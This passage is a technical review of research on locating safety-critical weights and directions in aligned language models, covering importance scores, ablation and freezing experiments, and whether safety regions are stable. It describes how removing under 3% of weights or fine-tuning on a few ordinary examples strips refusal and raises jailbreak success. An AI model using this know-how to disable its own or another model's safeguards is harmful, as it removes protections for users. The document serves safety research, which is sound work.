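The data used to compute a score determines which behaviour it measures, so with all three formulas a "safety score" is simply a score computed on refusals. Wei and colleagues collected refusals to 420 harmful instructions from AdvBench, which gave 7,220 prompt-response pairs, and sampled 128 pairs for each calculation. For the utility score, they sampled 128 pairs from a cleaned version of Alpaca after filtering out anything related to safety.

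Wanda and ActSVD were computed using only the response tokens. The prompt still affects the result because attention carries information from it into the response, but the layer inputs at the prompt tokens are not counted.

They also prepared a short version of the refusals that kept only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry", which reduced the average length from 176 tokens to 49. Both versions worked about equally well for identifying safety weights. The choice of text matters in principle, particularly with SNIP, because the loss measures the probability of one exact wording. A change that made the model say "I can't help" instead of "I am sorry" would raise the loss even though the model still refused.

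Wanda has a further limitation when we compare safety with utility. The weight is the same in both calculations, so the ratio of a weight's two scores is

‖Xⱼ‖ on refusals / ‖Xⱼ‖ on ordinary answers

which doesn't depend on the row i. Every weight in a column therefore has the same ratio. Wanda can pick out inputs that are unusually active during refusals, but it can't tell which of the outputs they feed are the ones that matter for refusing. SNIP can, since the gradient differs from row to row. Wei and colleagues found in early experiments that SNIP worked slightly better than Wanda, and they used it for their main results on weights.

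However, input sizes can be estimated from little data. Sun and colleagues reached a perplexity of 7.66 with a single calibration sample, close to the 7.26 they got with 128. This may be why Wanda's selections agree more across safety datasets than SNIP's do, as Li, Su and colleagues found in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026). This stability is useful for pruning, but a score that barely changes with the text is poorly suited to separating one behaviour from another.

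### Turning scores into a safety region

A list of scores has no natural boundary between important and unimportant weights, so the researcher has to set one. Wei and colleagues take the top q% of weights by safety score and the top p% by utility score, and keep the weights that are in the first set but not in the second:

S(p, q) = (top q% for safety) − (top p% for utility)

They apply both percentages separately to each row of each matrix. This practice comes from Sun and colleagues, who got a perplexity of 7.26 when they compared weights within rows and 7.95 across a whole matrix. They saw no such advantage in image classifiers, so comparing within rows isn't always better.

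The per-row rule limits what the safety set can show about localization. If q is 5, every row of 4,096 weights contributes about 205 of them, even if nothing in that row affects refusal. The safety set is therefore spread evenly over the network before the subtraction, and any unevenness afterwards shows where the safety and utility rankings differ, not where safety is strongest. With SNIP, the rule discards usable information, since all its scores estimate changes in the same loss and could be compared across the whole model. Wanda's scores depend on the scale of each layer's outputs, so some local comparison is unavoidable.

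The size of the region also depends largely on the thresholds. With p and q both at 5, the subtraction leaves 2.41% of Llama-2-7B-chat's weights, or about half of the top safety weights. Wei and colleagues tried values of p and q from 0.1 to 90 and compared the results under a limit of 3%. Their finding that about 3% of the weights are critical therefore shows that removing a set of that size was enough for the effect they wanted, but it does not measure how many weights take part in refusing.

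They call these single weights "neurons", which can mislead readers because most researchers use the word for a unit of the network together with a whole row or column of weights. Li and colleagues distinguish the two in their comparison of methods. In a matrix with 4,096 columns, 3% of the weights is about 123 per row on average. Removing them can disturb every unit in the layer, while removing 3% of the units would leave the other 97% intact.

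For directions, Wei and colleagues use a projection instead of a subtraction of sets. Let Πˢ project onto the strongest output directions for safety and Πᵘ onto the strongest for utility. The component they remove is

(I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW

The factor I − Πᵘ deletes any component along the chosen utility directions, so the removal leaves the layer's output along those directions unchanged for every input. This protects only the directions the researcher includes.

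### These scores rate W, not ΔW

These formulas all use the aligned model's weight matrix W, and none of them uses the base model's weights. Suppose that in the earlier two-weight example, alignment had raised the first weight from 0.4 to 0.5 and left the second at −2. The second weight's SNIP score would still be 16 times the first's, even though alignment didn't change it.

We can score the update by putting ΔW in place of W. The SNIP formula then estimates how much the loss would change if a weight returned to its value before alignment, and the Wanda formula gives the exact size of the change in the layer's output. In the example, Wanda's scores become 0.1 × 10 = 1 and 0, and SNIP's become 0.1 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.01 and 0. For ActSVD, we decompose ΔWX instead of WX.

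The difference is large in practice because updates are usually small relative to the weights they modify. Scoring W is a reasonable way to find which weights refusal depends on now, but it doesn't show what alignment changed. LSSF comes closer, since Zhou and colleagues project a difference between two models' weights.

The notation adds to the confusion because Wei and colleagues write ΔW for the component they remove, (I − Πᵘ)ΠˢW, which is part of the aligned model's own weights. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (Karamat and Chamon, 2026) uses the symbol the same way.

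Wei and colleagues' statement that safety-critical ranks make up about 2.5% of the total describes the size of an edit that the researchers chose, not the rank of the alignment update. The same is true of removing a single refusal direction. In one setting, they took the 96 strongest safety directions in each matrix and protected the 646 strongest utility directions, so the removed component has a rank of at most 96 out of 4,096, or 2.3%. In another, they took only six safety directions, or 0.15%. Someone could compute and remove a component of the same size from a model with no alignment training.

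### Expected Safety Impact

*Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer score based on an objection to SNIP. The first-order effect of changing a weight is the gradient multiplied by the size of the change. Using the gradient alone therefore assumes that every weight changes by the same amount, while SNIP's formula assumes that each weight changes in proportion to its own size. Qi, Wu and colleagues argue that neither assumption is realistic, because weights vary by different amounts in different parts of a network.

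Their Expected Safety Impact (ESI) uses a standard deviation σ as the typical size of a change. It also replaces the loss with S, the average probability that a judge model considers the responses safe:

ESI of weight θᵢ = |σ(θᵢ) × ∂S/∂θᵢ|

The gradient of S can't be computed directly because a model generates text by picking one token at a time, and these discrete choices aren't differentiable. Qi and colleagues use the Gumbel-Softmax relaxation, which replaces each chosen token with a weighted mixture of all possible tokens. They then match the tokens that the model shares with the judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B, so that the mixture can pass into the judge and the gradient can pass back.

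To test the score, they added random noise to the top-ranked weights and measured harmful compliance on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. A response counted only if GPT-4o gave it the worst of five ratings, so gibberish would not have counted as compliance. These are the results when they disturbed 1% of the weights:

| Weights chosen by | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B, base model |
|---|---|---|
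| No noise | 15.3% | 55.1% |
| Random choice | 15.6% | 55.1% |
| Gradient of the loss | 32.4% | 55.3% |
| Wanda | 36.8% | 55.4% |
| SNIP | 37.6% | 56.0% |
| ESI | 59.1% | 78.5% |

ESI clearly finds weights that weaken refusal when disturbed. The result hardly changed with a different judge model (59.3% for the Llama model). In ordinary models like these two, the highest scores were mostly in the value matrices and MLPs of the middle layers. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many MLPs, the highest scores were in the MLPs of the late layers.

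The argument against SNIP is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Setting a weight to zero changes it by its own size, so SNIP's factor is the right one for removal. The objection applies to other disturbances, such as noise or further fine-tuning, and Qi and colleagues tested only noise. Their comparison therefore favours ESI's assumption over SNIP's, but we can't tell from it which score would have done better if they had removed the weights.

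It's also unclear how much σ contributes. A single weight in a single checkpoint has no standard deviation, so σ has to be computed over a group of weights, and the paper does not specify which group. If the group is a whole matrix, σ is the same for every weight in it, and ESI ranks the weights within that matrix by gradient alone. The judge may matter more. In the table's Llama results, the gradient score and SNIP, which differ only in their assumption about the size of the change, are about five points apart, while ESI is more than 20 points above both. Running ESI with the ordinary loss, or SNIP with the judge, would settle the question.

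The Qwen column also illustrates the warning about W and ΔW. That model had no explicit safety alignment, and so no alignment update, but disturbing the weights ESI selected still raised harmful compliance by 23 points.

### Safety-critical singular vectors

Gu, Wang and Mao (2025), in *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, combine ActSVD with an ordinary decomposition of the weights. They split W into its own singular directions and compute ActSVD projections Πₛ and Πᵤ from the 128 strongest output directions on safety and utility data. Each output direction uᵢ of W then gets the score

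uᵢᵀΠₛuᵢ − uᵢᵀΠᵤuᵢ

The first term is the share of the direction's squared length that lies in the safety subspace, and the second is the share in the utility subspace. A direction with shares of 0.7 and 0.6 scores 0.1, while one with shares of 0.3 and 0 scores 0.3. The subtraction penalizes overlap with the utility subspace gradually, whereas Wei and colleagues' sets use a sharp cutoff.

The formula includes neither the direction's singular value nor its input side, so a direction can score highly even if it contributes little to W's output. This would be a serious flaw if the scores were used to locate refusal, but it matters less for Gu and colleagues, who use them to decide where to apply new safety training. They build a LoRA adapter from the top-scoring directions, set its strengths to zero and train from there. GuardSpace, a method from Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), also divides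 a model's weights into safety-relevant and safety-irrelevant parts, using a decomposition that accounts for how the inputs vary together.

Gu and colleagues tried their adapters on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ReFAT and CAT, two methods that train a model to keep refusing under simulated attack. The table shows harmful compliance averaged over plain requests and six kinds of attack, and utility averaged over four tests.

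| Adapter | ReFAT: harmful compliance | ReFAT: utility | CAT: harmful compliance | CAT: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 12.3% | 80.5 | 19.1% | 56.6 |
| Random singular vectors | 10.6% | 80.9 | 15.8% | 76.4 |
| Strongest singular vectors | 10.5% | 81.4 | 15.8% | 76.1 |
| Safety-critical singular vectors | 9.7% | 82.2 | 10.2% | 76.8 |

The scored directions did best in every column. With CAT, the new adapter raised utility by about 20 points over ordinary LoRA, but randomly chosen singular vectors achieved nearly all of that gain. The choice of directions made more difference to safety under CAT, where harmful compliance was 10.2% with the scored directions and 15.8% with random ones. That comparison needs some caution, because the paper lists identical figures for the random and the strongest vectors on all seven safety tests, which may be a copying error.

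## Removing or freezing the parts that score highest

A high importance score suggests that a behaviour depends on a weight or direction, and ablation tests this by removing that weight or direction. If harmful compliance then rises, the removed part may have produced the refusals. But removing any part of the same size might have had the same effect, or the damage may have left the model unable to write a refusal or anything else.

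Li and colleagues, who compared methods for finding safety regions, ask that a region be reliable, meaning that changing it changes the model's safety, and local, meaning that changing it changes little else. To show both, researchers need to measure utility as well as harmful compliance, and to compare the results with those from removing random sets of the same size. They should not use the test prompts to compute the scores or to choose how much to remove. Testing a range of removal sizes is more informative than testing one, because it shows whether refusals disappear before utility does.

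### Ablation in Llama-2-chat

The claim that safety depends on a small part of a model's weights comes largely from Wei and colleagues, who tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-chat.

When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest safety scores from the smaller model, it stopped refusing, but its utility fell from 58% to about 35%. Removing just the strongest safety direction lowered utility to 38%. Three of the six utility tests offer two possible answers and three offer four, so guessing would score about 37.5% on average. The damaged models had no ability left that these tests could detect, so their failure to refuse is not evidence that the removed parts were specific to safety. Wei and colleagues suggest that such parts also help the model write grammatically, which it has to do to refuse.

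They then kept the most useful weights and directions and removed only the remaining safety-related ones. The table gives the range of outcomes they list for each kind of removal.

| Removed from Llama-2-7B-chat | Harmful compliance | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 58% |
| Highest-scoring safety weights | about 100% | about 35% |
| Safety weights except those important for utility, under 1% of the model | 6–21% | 54–58% |
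| The same, 1% to 3% of the model | 70–92% | 51–53% |
| Safety directions outside the main utility directions, at most 2.3% of full rank | 65–71% | 57–59% |

Removing directions gave the cleaner result, because the model then answered about two thirds of the harmful requests and its utility hardly changed. Removing 1% to 3% of the weights reduced refusals more, but it also lowered utility by 5 to 7 points, a quarter to a third of the model's margin over guessing, so these weights matter mainly, but not only, for safety.

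Removing directions worked less well in the larger model. Harmful compliance reached only 30% to 41% when utility stayed at 60% or above. In the one listed case with 91% compliance, utility was 52%.

Wei and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into answering. One kind adds a string of text optimized to prevent refusals. The larger model resisted all the strings they tried, but after they removed less than 1% of its weights, it complied with 82% to 92% of the requests, with utility at about 60%. A removal too small to affect most plain requests can still make a model much more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

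### How much the 3% figure can support

Wei and colleagues listed the threshold combinations, among those they tried, that removed the most refusals with the least loss of utility. They computed the scores on other prompts, but they used the same 100 test requests to compare the combinations and to report the results. Choosing the best of many results on the same prompts makes that result look better than it would on new ones.

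This can't explain a rise from zero to 92%, since the 95% confidence interval for 92 out of 100 is about 85% to 96%. It could explain the small differences between combinations that determine whether the critical share is 2% or 3%. The scoring and test requests both came from AdvBench, so the results may not hold for other kinds of harmful requests.

The phrase-matching test for refusal is a more serious weakness, because it counts nonsense as compliance. The utility tests don't rule out nonsense, since they compare the probabilities of fixed answer options and never require the model to write a sentence. A person or another model would have to read the answers to find out how many gave usable help.

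Wei and colleagues report random removal only as a comparison for removing the weights with the lowest safety scores. Removing a random 10% of the weights reduced the smaller model's utility to below 50% and made the model less safe, while removing the lowest-scoring weights left utility mostly intact and slightly improved resistance to one kind of jailbreak. This comparison supports the ranking of the lowest-scoring weights, but it is not a control for removing 3% of the weights from near the top of the ranking.

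They compared their selected weights with attention heads, the parallel units within an attention block. For each head, they trained a simple classifier to tell harmful from harmless instructions using only that head's output. The classifiers were more than 95% accurate for about half of the 1,024 heads, and 78% accurate for the worst head. Yet removing the heads with the best classifiers caused fewer harmful answers, at the same utility, than removing the selected weights. Information about whether a request is harmful is present almost everywhere in the model, so finding it in a head doesn't show that refusal depends on that head.

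The same problem affects a test in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), which disabled the attention heads most important for reasoning. Classifiers could still separate the safety examples with almost 100% accuracy, so the paper concludes that refusal doesn't depend on deep reasoning. But a signal present in hundreds of heads would survive the loss of some of them, even if the model no longer acted on it. Counting the damaged model's refusals would be a more direct test.

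Finally, both models belong to one family and had similar safety training. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and attribute it to how few strongly safety-trained models were available at the time.

### Random removal in three models

In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) added the missing control and tested two more model families. They use "neuron" to mean a whole row or column of a weight matrix, and they call one a safety neuron if removing it changes the model's internal state by more than a set amount on every harmful request in a sample.

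The experiment set about 0.5% of the neurons to zero and compared this with removing an equal number of random neurons. Harmful compliance is an average over three sets of requests, and utility is an average over a knowledge test (MMLU) and school mathematics problems (GSM8K).

| Model | Measure | Unmodified | Random neurons removed | Safety neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Harmful compliance | 4.2% | 6.0% | 87.2% |
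| | Utility | 36.5 | 35.6 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Harmful compliance | 19.0% | 21.9% | 82.8% |
| | Utility | 70.6 | 68.4 | 67.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Harmful compliance | 36.7% | 38.6% | 86.5% |
| | Utility | 51.4 | 51.5 | 50.3 |

This is stronger evidence of causal concentration than the Llama-2 experiments alone. Removing random neurons had little effect on safety, and removing the safety neurons reduced utility by only about one point more than removing random ones. Llama-3 still solved 72.4% of the mathematics problems without its safety neurons, compared with 75.9% before. These problems require the model to write out an answer, so it had not become incoherent in general. However, Zhao and colleagues used keywords to judge harmful compliance, so it remains unclear how useful the answers to harmful requests were.

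The random control is fairly weak, because most randomly chosen neurons probably do little on any given prompt, while the safety neurons all have a large effect on harmful requests. A harder control would remove neurons with an equally large effect on ordinary text. If removing those neurons damaged utility but not refusals, and removing the safety neurons damaged refusals but not utility, we could rule out that refusal is simply the first behaviour to fail under any substantial damage.

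They also varied the number of safety neurons removed. Harmful compliance stayed low at first and then jumped, at about 0.1% of the neurons in Mistral, 0.15% in Llama-3 and 0.3% in Llama-2. Refusal had largely broken down by 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.4% respectively. Testing only one number would have missed the jump. For example, a researcher who removed only 0.1% in Llama-2 might have concluded that those neurons didn't matter.

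Even a clean ablation supports a limited claim, because refusing plain requests is only one part of safety. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, notes that localized refusal components suggest that some refusal behaviour is modular, but do not suggest that safety as a whole is a filter added to the model.

### How ablation can miss a cause or find a false one

Suppose a model has two parts, A and B, that each add 1 to a refusal signal when a request is harmful. The model refuses whenever the signal reaches 1. A third part, C, helps the model understand any text, and neither A nor B works without it.

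| Part removed | Refusal signal on a harmful request | Refuses harmful requests | Answers ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| A | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | No | Yes |
| C | 0 | No | No |

Either A or B is enough to cause refusals, so removing only one of them doesn't stop the refusals. Removing C does stop them, but only because the model needs C for everything. If we remove one part at a time and look only at refusals, we therefore wrongly conclude that neither A nor B matters and that C is the safety mechanism. A phrase-matching test would even record the model without C as fully compliant.

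We can catch the mistake about C by measuring utility, since ordinary answers fail too. To find A and B, we have to remove them together, and with thousands of parts we can't try every combination. Importance scores don't solve this, because they are also computed for one part at a time.

This kind of redundancy also produces a jump in the removal curve. Removing A has no visible effect, but removing B as well ends refusal. The jumps that Zhao and colleagues observed fit this pattern, though any behaviour with a threshold could produce them. In either case, the amount removed at the jump is enough to end refusal, but it may be less than the amount of the network that contributes to refusal.

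### Compensation and the choice of replacement

In the example, B does the same thing whether or not A is present. In real models, the remaining parts may also change what they do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer often compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious explanation for the compensation.

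*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured how much the rest of a model compensates when a single attention head is removed. It tested Pythia-1B, a small open model, over a million tokens of text, comparing each head's direct contribution to the output with the change after removing that head. If a head directly adds 2 to a word's score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up 1.5. The model partly compensated for many heads in the later layers, but removing one of them still changed the output by a small but noticeable amount.

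Removing one part at a time will therefore often understate what the part normally does, so a small effect from a single ablation is weak evidence that the part is unimportant. Neither paper studied refusal, so they don't establish that safety mechanisms have backups.

Both papers replaced the disabled part's output with its output on a different prompt instead of setting it to zero. This matters because the part may never output zero. Suppose a unit outputs 10 on harmless requests and 11 on harmful ones. Setting it to zero removes the difference, but also removes a constant 10 that later layers may rely on. Setting it to 10, its output on harmless requests, removes only the difference.

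Wei and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both set weights to zero, which also deletes constants of this kind. The problem could be large for weights that multiply the few very large inputs that Sun and colleagues found. These weights tend to get high Wanda scores, which may help explain why removing the highest-scoring weights destroys utility. To correct for this, a researcher could add a constant to each output equal to the average contribution of the deleted weights. If refusals still disappeared, the loss of information in those weights would be a more likely cause than the missing constants.

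When the question is what alignment training did, the natural replacement is the base model's weight.

### Freezing the safety weights before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning destroys safety by overwriting a few critical weights, freezing those weights should protect the model. Wei and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B-chat. They froze the weights with the highest safety scores, fine-tuned the rest on ordinary examples from Alpaca, and measured the model's compliance with harmful requests.

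| Share of weights frozen | After 10 examples | After 50 examples | After 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 19.2% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing reduced the damage from ten examples but made almost no difference after a hundred. Even with 67% of the weights frozen, harmful compliance reached 89%, compared with 94% without freezing. With only 100 test requests, a gap of five points could easily be due to chance.

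The 9.6% row is the most relevant to localization. Freezing that share of the weights, the smallest amount frozen, provided no protection. The critical sets in the ablation experiments, which contained up to 3% of weights, all lay within the top tenth by safety score. If Wei and colleagues used the same scores here, freezing 9.6% kept every critical weight at its original value.

This undermines the argument that safety is fragile because it is localized. Removing a small set of weights can destroy refusal, but ordinary fine-tuning can evidently do the same without changing that set, so the ablation result may not explain the fragility, even if it is correct.

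Fine-tuning can get around frozen weights in several ways. A frozen weight still multiplies its input, so changes in earlier layers can alter its output. Training can also strengthen a tendency to answer until it outweighs an intact tendency to refuse. Wei and colleagues favour this general kind of explanation, in which fine-tuning creates new pathways that bypass the original mechanism.

The safety-relevant direction in weight space may also be spread over the whole model. If its squared length is spread evenly over all the weights, freezing two thirds of them leaves one third of that squared length in the weights that can still change. The slope of the loss along the best remaining direction is then √(1/3), or about 58%, of the original slope. Fine-tuning can still move the model towards compliance, but more slowly, which would fit Wei and colleagues' finding that freezing helped after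 ten examples but not after a hundred.

Li and colleagues suggest another possibility, functional compensation, in which other neurons take over the role of a frozen region. This would explain why refusal might survive the removal of a region, but it is less clear how it would explain the loss of refusal while the region's weights are still intact.

### Does the refusal signal survive fine-tuning?

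Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the signal directly in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training until it refused every request in their test, then fine-tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples, which raised its compliance with harmful requests to about 60%. To follow the decision to refuse or comply through the network, they passed the state after each layer through the model's output layer and compared the scores of typical refusal and compliance words.

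In the fine-tuned model, the refusal words still gained strength through the middle and late layers, but the compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. This supports the idea that fine-tuning outweighs refusal instead of erasing it. But the method only reads the intermediate states, so it doesn't show which of them determine the answer.

To test cause and effect, Guo and colleagues copied the state at the first position of the response from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the state after the final layer restored 96.9% of the difference between refusal and compliance scores, and they identify that layer as the main cause of the change. The result confirms that the two models differ, but it doesn't show that the difference originates in the final layer. Only a normalization step and the output matrix follow that layer, so copying its state would transfer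 nearly the whole difference wherever in the network it arose.

Guo and colleagues also found that retraining on ten safety examples was enough to return harmful compliance to zero. Without any retraining, starting the response with an apology reduced it from 59.6% to 2.1%. They take these results as a sign that the model retains its knowledge of what to refuse. The apology result is weaker evidence than the retraining result, since even a model without safety training might follow "I'm sorry" with a refusal.

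### Studies in which freezing helped

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, report that freezing weights during fine-tuning reduced harmful compliance. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B and tested it on plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak. Average harmful compliance was 54% with no weights frozen, and 34%, 21% and 18% with 10%, 30% and 50% of the weights frozen. In another experiment, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K. Freezing the 10% of weights most important for safety reduced harmful compliance from 20.8% to 9.2%, while accuracy on the mathematics problems fell only from 41.2% to 40.4%.

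In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues used the same model as Wei and colleagues, but they ranked weights by gradient size alone, trained on mathematics, and included jailbreaks in the test. Where they list results by type of request, the fine-tuned models answered none of the plain requests, so most or all of the benefit probably came from resistance to jailbreaks. Wei and colleagues tested plain requests after training that had already made the model answer nearly all of them. Freezing may help when fine-tuning only weakens refusal, but not when it removes nearly all refusal.

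Kim and colleagues improved the result by changing what they froze. They rewrote each weight matrix W as WU, where the columns of U are the main directions of the layer's inputs when the model processes harmful requests paired with refusals. Freezing an entry of WU fixes how one output responds to a whole input direction. With 10% of these entries frozen, almost every original weight is involved in some constraint, but 98% of the weights can still change as long as their changes cancel out along the protected directions. Harmful compliance fell to 6.9%, with mathematics accuracy at 39.0%.

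Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that safety is spread over many individual weights but more concentrated in suitable directions. However, freezing only 1% of the new entries gave 6.8%, about the same as freezing 10%. The change of coordinates may explain some of the benefit, because their optimizer adjusts its step size separately for each entry and so produces different updates in different coordinates. A run in the new coordinates with nothing frozen would show how much of the protection comes from freezing.

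*Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* also reports that a model with certain safety-critical components frozen kept its safety while adapting to new tasks. The project's page, *Superficial SA Hypothesis*, gives their share as 7.5%. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* identifies, at a coarser scale, a block of neighbouring middle layers as crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones. Li and colleagues cite it as evidence that freezing works, although they could not reproduce the step that determines exactly which layers are in the block.

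Zhao and colleagues trained selected safety neurons on refusals before the model learned GSM8K. Strengthening all the safety neurons this way barely helped: harmful compliance in Llama-2-7B-chat after GSM8K was 38%, instead of 41% without it. Strengthening only those that didn't overlap with neurons important for general text reduced it to 26%, and in Mistral reduced it from 79% to 41%. This shows that extra safety training in well-chosen places can last longer. Li and colleagues also count the result as evidence for freezing, but it doesn't show that leaving existing weights unchanged protects them.

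The benefit didn't appear in Kim and colleagues' comparison. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the version that avoids overlapping neurons ended at 20.7% harmful compliance, almost the same as the 20.8% without protection. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it ended at 55%, compared with 9% without protection. Training a few neurons on refusals is unlikely to make a model six times as compliant, so a difference in the amount of earlier safety training may explain part of the gap.

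Other ways of restricting an update also become less protective as training continues. In Guo and colleagues' safety-trained Llama model, LoRA fine-tuning on 100 examples raised harmful compliance to only 11%, compared with about 60% for full fine-tuning. After 5,000 examples, the rates were 31% and 68%. Short training runs can therefore make the protection look much stronger than it would be after longer training.

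Freezing can also protect a model simply by making it learn less. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) notes that freezing critical parameters preserves safety but limits how well a model can adapt. To separate this effect from that of protecting the safety weights themselves, researchers would need to freeze random sets of weights of the same size and compare the models once they had learned the new task equally well. Neither Wei and colleagues' freezing table nor Kim and colleagues' GSM8K comparison includes a random set, so neither experiment in the dispute over whether freezing works shows that any effect is specific to the safety weights.

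## Checking that a safety region is stable and specific to safety

An ablation shows what one model loses when researchers remove a region found with one set of prompts. If the region is a real component of the model, researchers should find roughly the same weights when they use prompts about other kinds of harm. If it is a safety component, it should also matter more for refusing than for the model's other abilities. Tests of these two properties have given weaker support for safety regions than the best ablations have.

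### Looking for the same region ten times

Li and colleagues tested four published approaches for the first property, which they call convergent identifiability. They ran each approach on ten sets of harmful requests. One set came from the paper that introduced the approach and, for most approaches, the other nine came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection that covers many kinds of harm. They computed the IoU of the ten resulting regions, which is the number of weights in all ten divided by the number in at least one. In a second test, they computed the IoU after removing from every region the weights that the same approach ranked highly on ordinary Alpaca instructions.

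| Method | What it selects | IoU of ten regions | IoU without utility weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Safety neurons (Zhao and colleagues) | Rows and columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Entries of a LoRA adapter | 0.01, 0.39 and 0.45 | 0.001, 0.08 and 0.09 |
| Safety layers | A block of layers | None identified | None identified |

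The ranges cover four models and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cutoffs. Li and colleagues conclude that current methods don't find a stable region that is independent of the dataset.

The NLSR results are the hardest to interpret. NLSR trains an especially safe LoRA adapter and selects the largest entries of its two thin matrices. Different pairs of thin matrices can have the same product, so two adapters could change the model in nearly the same way but have different large entries.

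The layer method, from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, has two steps. The first is to compare the model's internal states on pairs of harmless prompts with its states on pairs of one harmless and one harmful prompt. A gap between the two kinds of pair appears in the middle layers, and Li and colleagues found the same pattern with all ten datasets. The second step is to find the exact edges of the block of safety layers by multiplying the weights of a candidate block by a constant and counting how many harmless but alarming-sounding questions, such as how to kill a Python process, the model then refuses.

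Li and colleagues could not reproduce this second step. The original code for counting refusals was not available, and their counts for Llama 2 differed from the published ones even before any scaling. Across three different sets of questions, the peaks in refusal gave different upper edges: layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 in Llama 2, and layers 13, 16 and 28 in Llama 3. These models do seem to begin separating harmful from harmless prompts in the middle layers, but the method doesn't give a consistent list of layers to protect.

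### How much ten regions can share at an IoU of 0.29

SNIP's IoU on Llama-2-7B-chat was 0.29 when each region held the top 1% of weights. It is tempting to read this as the regions having 29% of their weights in common, but with ten regions the common part can be much larger. Suppose that each region has 1,000 weights:

| Weights in all ten regions | Remaining weights | Weights in at least one region | IoU |
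|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 2,000, each in only one region | 2,800 | 0.29 |
| 316 | 760, each in nine of the ten regions | 1,076 | 0.29 |

In the first row, 80% of every region belongs to a common core, and the IoU is low only because ten separate remainders add up to a large union. The second row has the same IoU with a much smaller core. These are close to the two extremes. If I is the IoU of ten equally large regions and c is the core's share of each region, then

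10I / (9 + I) ≤ c ≤ 10I / (1 + 9I)

The core makes up between 31% and 80% of each region at an IoU of 0.29, and between 74% and 96% at 0.72, Wanda's highest value. The formula applies to SNIP and Wanda because both select a fixed percentage of the weights.

IoU can't rise when we add another region, since the intersection can only shrink and the union can only grow. Ten-way values therefore look worse than the pairwise values more common in this literature. Any two regions have an IoU of 0.67 in the first row of the table and 0.86 in the second. Ten regions of equal size with a ten-way IoU of 0.29 always have an average pairwise IoU of at least 0.5.

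Chance overlap is far lower, about 0.005 for two random 1% sets, as in Adewuyi and colleagues' experiment. If ten random 1% sets were drawn from a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, almost certainly no single weight would appear in all ten.

Li and colleagues' results therefore rule out identical regions, but the regions could still all share a large set of weights. The ideal they use, an IoU of 1, is very strict because each SNIP and Wanda dataset had only 128 examples, and a weight that barely makes the cutoff on one sample can easily miss it on the next.

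### Much of the common core also serves ordinary text

The second test is more damaging to the idea of a safety region. Li and colleagues subtracted the same utility region from all ten safety regions, which can shrink both their intersection and their union. The IoU falls only if the intersection loses a larger share of its weights than the union does. With the top 1% of weights for safety and the top 2% for utility, SNIP's IoU on Llama-2-7B-chat fell from 0.29 to 0.18, so the intersection must have lost at least 38% of its weights (1 − 0.18/0.29).

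If the utility region were unrelated to safety, it would contain about 2% of the core. It actually contains at least 53% for Wanda, and between 67% and 74% for Zhao and colleagues' neurons, depending on the model. Much of what the ten searches agree on is therefore also important for following harmless instructions. This fits the earlier observation that Wanda's scores change little with the text.

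A neuron's high utility score doesn't prove that the model's utility depends on it. In Zhao and colleagues' ablation, refusals collapsed while utility fell only slightly. Either the model can do without most of the neurons that score highly for both safety and utility, or the two studies' settings selected different neurons. Researchers could test this by removing only these shared neurons and measuring refusals and utility.

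### Which differences between datasets matter

Li and colleagues also added the datasets one at a time to see whether the overlap levelled off. With Zhao and colleagues' method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, excluding utility neurons, the last of the nine similar datasets lowered the IoU by only 3.3%. When they reversed the order, the original paper's dataset came last and lowered the IoU by 23.7%. They conclude that the overlap does not converge. But the final IoU is the same in either order, so the contrast mainly shows that one dataset differed from the other nine. Those nine came from a single collection and were almost identical in average meaning, so the levelling-off in the first order is little evidence of how the region would hold up on new kinds of data.

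To vary the content more, they built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as cybercrime, drugs or violence. SNIP and Wanda regions overlapped more when the two topics were closer in meaning, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77. For Zhao and colleagues' neurons, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. The SNIP and Wanda correlations use ten pairs made from five topics, and the pairs are not independent because each topic appears in four of them. Even if we ignore this dependence, SNIP's correlations on Llama-2-7B-chat are not statistically significant.

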